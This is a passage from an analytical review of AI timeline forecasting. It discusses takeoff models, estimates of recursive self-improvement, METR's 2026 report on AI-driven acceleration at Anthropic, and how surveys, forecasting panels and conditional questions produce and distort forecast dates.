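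Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. Progress would hit a wall, for example, if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030 and companies found no new way to turn spending into better AI. Many of the sceptics in the previous section expect something close to this, so his conclusion doesn't rebut their view. He also couldn't check the model against the past, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

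Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, covers much more of the economy than the AI Futures Model, which takes the growth of compute as given. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate equations for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. AI can therefore improve chips as well as algorithms, and investors can respond by buying more chips.

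Davidson derived the effective compute needed for full automation from comparisons with the human brain. Users of his model also choose how much more effective compute it takes to automate all research tasks than to automate the first 20%. If the gap were a thousandfold, and effective compute grew 17.5x a year, AI would cross it in 2.4 years even without speeding up research. A large gap gives AI years to accelerate research before it can replace the researchers, so the transition is less abrupt than with a small gap. The brain comparison is a weak basis for a date, and the measured trends in the AI Futures Model are probably a better one. But Davidson's model is better suited to forecasts that extend into the 2030s, by which time AI could have affected the supply of chips.

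### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers whether automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. It concludes that the evidence is preliminary but consistent with such an explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

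Their main evidence is Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's analysis of past progress, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The first case in the table above gives a similar result if its first doubling takes four months instead of twelve.

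The condition that nothing else limits progress is hard to meet. Limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far this will extend to new methods. Training runs can take three months or more, so a company that had to train each new model from scratch could produce at most about four generations a year, however capable its AI researchers were. Chan and colleagues note that companies can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its main training.

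They also write that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. For this they cite Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, who ask whether today's loop could keep accelerating AI progress if companies stopped adding staff and chips. It could if

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

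They measure capability in points on the ECI. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5, so the score rises by about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, or by one point for each gain of roughly 15%. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

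The middle term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift in a survey, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points. Meeting the threshold of 15% per point would have required AI to make research about ten times as productive over the same period.

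Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true uplift was twofold, as Kokotajlo estimates, the gain was only about 4% a point. But the threshold falls from 15% to about 8% if r is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues quote, and the gain implied by the fourfold survey figure would then exceed it. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining itself is fairly safe if uplift is near twofold, but not if the survey was accurate and r is high.

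The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent gains per point may be larger. Writing for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

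Even a loop that passes the threshold may stop early. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is likely to be better at some parts of AI research than at others.

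They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could become superhuman at writing code and tuning training runs while improving slowly at work where good data are scarce or results take months to judge. In that case, a SAR could arrive years before TED-AI, and the AI Futures Model's date for a SAR would be much more reliable than its date for AI that could do most expert work.

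## Updating a forecast when a measurement surprises it

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in its research. Five days later, the AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts with much earlier dates. To get some of the new dates, it went back to its model and kept only the simulations that agreed with METR's report.

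### Keeping the runs that match

Each simulation, or run, of the AI Futures Model produces a complete history, with the pace of AI progress over time and a date for every milestone. To take account of a new measurement, forecasters do a large number of runs, discard those that disagree with it, and read new dates from the rest. If E stands for the measurement, they are estimating

P(T ≤ t | C, E) = P(T ≤ t and E | C) ÷ P(E | C)

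When all the runs assume condition C, the updated forecast is the fraction of runs matching the measurement that reach the target by date t.

The table shows 1,000 invented runs, grouped by their AI-attributable acceleration in May and November 2026.

| Acceleration in May | Acceleration in November | Runs | Runs with a SAR before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 700 | 70 |
| 1.2x | 1.3x | 260 | 52 |
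| 1.1x | 1.7x | 25 | 24 |
| 1.2x | 1.7x | 15 | 10 |

Of the 1,000 runs, 156 have a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2028, a probability of 16%. If researchers measure an acceleration of 1.7x in November, only 40 runs match. A SAR arrives before 2028 in 34 of those, so the probability rises to 85%. If the researchers also learn that the acceleration was 1.2x in May, 15 runs are left and the probability falls to 67%. Growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than growth from 1.1x to 1.7x, and slower growth means a later SAR.

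Strict filtering treats the measurement as exact. Suppose instead that a study has a 50% chance of reporting 1.7x if that is the true figure, a 10% chance if the truth is 1.3x, and a 1% chance if it is 1.2x. Weighting the runs by these chances gives a probability of 43% after the November measurement, about half of what strict filtering gives. Slow runs are so common in this model that even a small chance of a misleading study lowers the probability substantially.

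### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Zvi quotes the list of what they saw. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

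The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds benchmarks that aren't publicly available. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the newest scores come from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

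Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI.

Some of the evidence for that 80% is public. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, and in May it had criticised Anthropic's previous staff survey for its sample size and framing (METR, 2026).

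AI probably didn't cause the start of the acceleration. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the model's identifiable gains to human research, as Zvi recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The 80% figure applies only to October 2026.

Most of the evidence that METR found informative is missing from the public report, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR writes that the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

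### Faster progress and faster staff

METR's 2x figure is the change in Anthropic's overall pace from all causes. Lifland and colleagues estimate that this implies an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. Attributing 80% of the change to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). For METR's outer values of 1.3x and 3x, the same calculation gives 1.2x and 2.4x.

An acceleration of 1.7x is much harder to achieve than an uplift of 1.7x for staff. Faster researchers don't enlarge training runs, and they still need chips to test better algorithms. A rough formula shows both effects:

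acceleration = s + (1 − s) × u^a

Here u is the uplift, s is the share of progress that comes from growing training compute, and a measures how much research output depends on labour. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3.5x, as estimated earlier, s is 0.56. The table sets a at 0.5, which means labour and experiment compute matter equally and AI adds only labour.

| Staff uplift | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Acceleration of overall progress |
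|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.4x |
| 6.8x | 2.6x | 1.7x |
| 10.8x | 3.3x | 2x |

If algorithms improve 3.5x a year, making every researcher twice as productive would speed up overall progress by less than 20%. Speeding it up by 1.7x would require making researchers nearly 7x as productive, or 2.6x if research needed no chips for experiments (a = 1). If algorithms instead improve 20x a year, as the recent growth in time horizons may imply, the 7x figure falls to 4.3x.

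In August, Kokotajlo put the uplift for coders at AI companies at only 2x. Kwa (2026) argues that it was already higher for researchers at Anthropic in the second quarter, when contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone gave an uplift of more than 2x if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The 12x from the Slack polls would more than explain the 1.7x, but METR trusts those answers least. So either uplift at Anthropic is well above most careful estimates, or AI accounts for less than 1.7x.

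### The November revision

Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the fastest of the August forecasts, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November 2026 below 4%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs consistent with that figure, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, just three months later. In the median remaining run, AI had matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The group also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, which moved the date later for the reason shown in the invented table.

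They compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Main assumption | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7x in November | The model is right about what follows such an acceleration | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | Each point adds more uplift than the last, at the recent rate of increase | July or December 2027 |
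| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research stay on trend | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop | During 2027 |
| Staff uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

After weighing all of these, the authors arrived at the forecasts quoted earlier: a SAR probably in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published quickly because the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

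The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and the research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that uses the filtered runs to guide its inputs. Davidson's model also requires that software alone can sustain the loop, and the evidence on that is preliminary. The uplift method gives the latest date, even though the self-reports behind it may be too high. But it ignores any further acceleration from automation, and the authors think exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption.

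### Objections to the measurement

Philosopher Toby Ord argues that the benchmark scores may show a single jump. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for this, Ord reads the scores as showing only a 1.4x speedup in progress. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, its contribution would be 1.3x, within the range many forecasters had expected.

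Anthropic's figures for the spring give his reading some support. The company's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on its index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress, while the later Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it. But the spring figures don't include the three unreleased models. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out, and nearly always got about 2x.

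Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the 2x estimate more seriously, which is a reasonable ground for trusting the estimate more than the public scores alone would justify. But nobody outside the two organisations can check that evidence, which is the best answer to Ord's objection.

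How much Anthropic's progress appears to have accelerated also depends on what it is compared with. METR acknowledges that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the 1.9x becomes 1.6x. The acceleration also looks smaller next to other companies' models. Ramez Naam made this point about Mythos Preview, which took Claude from substantially behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, doubted that Naam's comparison was meaningful, and Zvi thinks it is better to compare Claude with its earlier versions.

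The comparison matters because a company that is behind can copy proven methods, but loses that advantage once it takes the lead. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should fall now that it is ahead. The same problem arises with revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic's 10x. The combined growth rate therefore rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up. Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether catching up could explain METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but he came away convinced by it.

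Anthropic's index mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, which AI is much better at. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times longer than on METR's standard tasks. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. These estimates imply a gap of 40 to 60 times between easily checked software tasks and ordinary work at AI companies. A constant gap wouldn't change the acceleration, and Redwood's author doesn't think the gap between METR's tasks and company work is growing quickly. But a SAR must be able to choose research directions, and an index of checkable tasks can't show whether AI is getting better at that twice as fast.

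The index may also understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next year. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in that finding.

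### Reusing a model that had just failed

A measurement that was very unlikely under a model is evidence against the model itself, as well as against its slow runs. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the AI Futures Model and thought that, if it was wrong, a better model would have given this result a 20% chance. Even if the AI Futures Model gave the result as much as a 4% chance, their confidence in it should fall to 44%. Filtering leaves out this step because it changes which inputs the forecasters believe but keeps the equations the same.

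That is a problem if the acceleration came from something the equations leave out. The surviving runs would then match the measurement for the wrong reason, and their dates for a SAR would mean little. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions. This is a good reason to give the February 2027 date little weight, and they treat it as only one input. Their wider claim that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 also has support from the simpler extrapolations, though these use much of the same data.

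The *AI 2027* team changed their view of the present as much as their forecast. In an earlier review of the scenario, they had estimated uplift at only 17% of what it predicted for that point, according to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI. In November they concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift and acceleration are different quantities, but the team had gone from thinking that AI was helping research much less than they predicted to thinking that it was helping more.

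### Who changed their minds

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and considers METR's report a big update towards superintelligence arriving within one to two years. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year. Before the report, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had argued that Anthropic's early-2027 date for powerful AI was unlikely to be right. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Zvi was not surprised and made only minor changes to his views.

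These reactions show that informed people find METR credible, but they add little evidence about Anthropic, since everyone was responding to the same report. Tadepalli accepts the measurement but disputes the step from AI research to other fields, which METR didn't study.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but the uncertainty in that estimate is much larger than its distance from two. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the present pace and what it expects from its next models.

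Anthropic has an incentive to impress investors. It made its listing documents public on 26 October, and reports put its possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). But crossing the threshold commits the company to stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development, which gives it a reason not to announce the crossing early. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace.

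### How the medians have moved

The published dates of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead since April 2025 are for four different targets, and the conditions attached to them have changed as well:

| Published | Forecaster | Target | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | No catastrophe, slowdown or significant supply disruption |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo (model result) | Automated Coder | 2029 | Not settled |
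| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Not settled |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Fastest feasible development |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | Fastest feasible development |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | Fastest feasible development |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 | Fastest feasible development |
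| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | In 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | None given (35–65% before 2028) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Kokotajlo's dates for an Automated Coder were already getting earlier before METR's study. Lifland's median was 2030 in both April 2025 and August 2026, although the second forecast was for a somewhat easier target.

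The November revision was a much larger change for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. A SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so anyone who thinks a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 must expect an Automated Coder by then. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder therefore moved at least two years earlier in less than three months. The August and November conditions are so similar that differences in wording can explain very little of this shift.

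## Surveys, forecasting panels and conditional questions

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a handful of people who share one model. Surveys and forecasting panels collect estimates from hundreds or thousands of people, who can use any method they like. Any one person's mistakes have less effect in a large group, but the way the answers are combined into one date can move that date by decades.

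### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that, for the latest survey, the group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues and about 10% replied. The results were not published until September 2026. The median date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, and 2098 for full automation of labour, 18 years earlier. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

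The two dates are still 56 years apart. Slow deployment can't explain the gap, because both questions are only about when machines could do the work better and at lower cost than people.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that all its estimates assume human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Portfolio gives the 2042 date without mentioning this assumption, which does not necessarily rule out a deliberate slowdown. A nuclear war would clearly violate it, but a treaty limiting AI might not, depending on whether a respondent considers the treaty a disruption of science.

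AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* combines 1,714 people's answers into a single date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2047. AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the years that match three given probabilities, and the other half for the probabilities at three given years. It fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

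*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) publishes the raw answers, which differed greatly between the two framings. People asked when HLMI would reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The 2047 date combines the answers of both groups, whose separate medians were about 2043 and 2063.

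Averaging probabilities also gives a lot of influence to a confident minority. If three people put the chance of HLMI by some year at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski used medians and combined the HLMI and full-automation answers, which changed the 2023 results considerably:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
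| AI Impacts' method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| AI Impacts' method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

AI Impacts itself published 2116 for full automation. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much surer that the survey should show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, most answers are close to 0% or 100%, so a figure in the middle reflects few respondents' views.

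### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel. At its launch in 2025, the panel included computer scientists, people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reports separately. AI Impacts invites a new sample each time, so some of the change between its surveys could come from differences in who replied. A panel avoids much of this problem. The institute compared the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart on how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

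Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked in what year they will agree, assuming they do. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different target, the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. The results are probably based on the fuller definition, since it appears right next to them.

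The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Here the condition is the arrival of the target itself. It removes every future in which AGI comes after 2100 or never, whether the cause is a treaty, a war or a technical dead end. What remains is a forecast of when AGI arrives among the futures where it arrives this century, and its median has to be earlier than the overall one. Suppose a single person gave exactly the experts' median answers:

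| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

She thinks AGI is less likely than not to arrive by 2050. Her overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That happens around 2057 if the conditional chance rises linearly between 2050 and 2065.

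No actual panellist need hold those views, because the medians of separate questions can come from different people. Three invented panellists show why it is wrong to multiply them:

| Panellist | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The product of the first two medians is 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is 30%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. To find the median overall chance, the institute would have to multiply each panellist's own answers and then take the median. Correcting the date, however, can only move it later, because anyone with some doubt about AGI before 2100 has an overall median later than their conditional one, and nobody has an earlier one. A panellist who puts the chance of AGI before 2100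 below 50% has no overall median this century.

The 80% is also a forecast of a vote, and the Forecasting Research Institute has misreported answers to such a question before. In 2025 it asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the scenario's probability. After criticism from readers, including titotal, it corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. A panellist can be certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and still think that scenario has almost no chance of happening. The 2026 question does ask for a probability, but a majority might take years to accept that a qualifying system exists.

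The dates of 2039 and 2065 also don't show the full range of opinion. They are probably medians of individual panellists' answers. If so, they reflect a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation across all the panel's questions to individual experts' uncertainty and about half to disagreement between them. If AGI dates follow the same pattern, a range that included the disagreement would be roughly 40% wider.

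In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked superforecasters when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. They gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median superforecaster answers in the 2026 panel correspond to a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about how soon AGI will come much more than about whether it will come this century.

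### Metaculus

Anyone can register with Metaculus, make forecasts and revise them at any time. The site combines forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Its main AGI question is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To qualify, a single system must pass a long adversarial conversation test, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 from about 1,900 forecasters. For the easier target, "weakly general AI", the median was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters.

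| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Researchers published at six AI venues | Invited experts; superforecasters | Anyone who registers |
| How many | 1,580 in the analysis | At least 264 | About 1,900 |
| Target | HLMI | AGI, by majority vote of the panel | First general AI system |
| Condition | No major disruption of science | The vote succeeds before 2100 | None |
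| Pooling | Mean of fitted curves | Median | Median favouring recent forecasts |
| Median date | 2042 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | October 2032 |
| Date of answers | December 2024 | April–May 2026 | July 2026 |

Metaculus forecasters have to allow for wars, bans and technical failure, whereas the institute's panellists could set those cases aside when they named a year. If the panellists had allowed for them too, their forecast would have been later than 2050, and so more than 18 years after the Metaculus forecast of 2032. Part of this gap exists because the two groups were forecasting different targets. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably keener to forecast it.

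The forecasts have moved in the same direction, toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues at RAND report that Metaculus forecasts went from 50 years away to five, and they think similar shifts in surveys and compute models strengthen the evidence. This agreement strengthens it only partly, because survey respondents and Metaculus users see the same news about AI. 80,000 Hours compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved their dates earlier but none was especially reliable. All the answers in the table predate METR's November report on Anthropic.

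### Asking about both branches

An official can't learn from any of these questions how the date would change if she acted. Metaculus's conditional pairs come closer. Each pair links two yes-or-no questions, and forecasters give the probability of one event twice, first supposing that the other event happens and then supposing that it doesn't. Once the outcome of the other event is known, Metaculus cancels the forecasts whose condition wasn't met.

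The two answers can differ because of what the event would cause, but also because of what it would indicate. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might think that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that governments are much more likely to sign a treaty limiting AI if progress is fast. This forecaster would treat a signed treaty as evidence of fast progress.

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
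|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| Target by 2032 with a treaty | 50% | 10% |
| Target by 2032 without a treaty | 80% | 20% |

A forecaster might believe that a treaty always makes the target less likely. Of 100 possible futures, she expects 35 to have a treaty, and 30 of those to have fast progress. AI reaches the target in 15.5 of the 35, or 44%. The other 65 have no treaty, mostly because progress is slow, and AI reaches the target in 25 of them, or 38%. Her correct answers would therefore be 44% with a treaty and 38% without one. An official who assumed the treaty caused the difference would conclude that treaties speed AI up.

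A better question would specify the state of AI when the decision is made. For instance, forecasters could estimate the chance of reaching the target by 2032, with and without a treaty, if the leading time horizon is one month when governments meet. This would remove much of the problem, but fewer people would understand the question.

### Choosing the events that matter

A forecaster could condition on countless events, and the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees are a way of choosing among them. The forecaster starts with a question about the distant future and looks for earlier events whose outcomes would most change her answer. Each outcome becomes a branch, from which she can look for the next event.

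Let p be her present probability for the distant question and q the probability of the nearer event. Let p₁ be what she would say if the event happened and p₀ what she would say if it didn't. The simplest measure of the event's value is how far she expects her forecast to move:

expected shift = q × |p₁ − p| + (1 − q) × |p₀ − p|

For her answers to be consistent, p must equal q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀. Suppose she now gives a 40% chance that some target arrives by 2035, and considers three events that could happen by the end of 2028:

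| Event | Chance (q) | Forecast if it happens (p₁) | Forecast if not (p₀) | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably completes month-long projects | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20 points |
| Governments ban large training runs worldwide | 5% | 2% | 42% | 3.8 points |
| A new model tops a popular ranking | 90% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 0.9 points |

A ban would change her forecast more than anything else in the table, lowering it by 38 points. But a ban probably won't happen, and its absence would hardly change her forecast, so she can expect to learn five times as much from the question about month-long projects. An official planning for emergencies might still care more about the ban.

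More refined versions use information theory to calculate how much of the forecaster's uncertainty an answer would remove on average. They give the same order for the three events here, at about 13%, 3% and 0.1%.

In 2024 the institute tried the method on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find earlier events that would be informative about that risk. Conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters suggested that the resulting questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The sample is small, and nobody can yet check whether those events help predict extinction.

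The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. AI outperforming human researchers on month-long research projects would be an informative event, since the estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where this happens. That figure is presumably for the superforecasters, since the experts' median was already higher. Much of the disagreement between the groups may therefore be about whether AI will be able to do such projects, and less about what would follow if it could.

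Sarma and colleagues want agencies to choose events of this kind in advance and reassess their plans when one occurs. Their examples are AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

A forecaster can also split the target into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example for AGI is a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Their target is AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour.

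| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
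| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The format usefully lets readers remove conditions. The last five steps, which cover derailment, multiply to 38%. A reader who assumes no derailment can drop them and multiply only the first five, which gives 1.1%. The forecasters were therefore pessimistic mostly for technical reasons. They especially doubted that AI could learn physical and social skills quickly, because it would have to practise in the real world. They pointed out that self-driving cars had learned more slowly than teenagers despite enormous investment.

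One of a commenter's two objections to the essay's method was that the steps are not all necessary, because a great success in one can make up for a failure in another. If algorithms turn out to be much more efficient than the brain, AI may be cheap to run without any breakthrough in hardware. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by calculating the chance that all five will be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

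The other objection is that success at one step should raise the estimates for the rest. Imagine three steps that each have a 50% chance when considered separately. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose the real uncertainty is whether AI is an easy or a hard problem, with even odds. If it is easy, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is hard, 10%. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, yet the chance that all three succeed is

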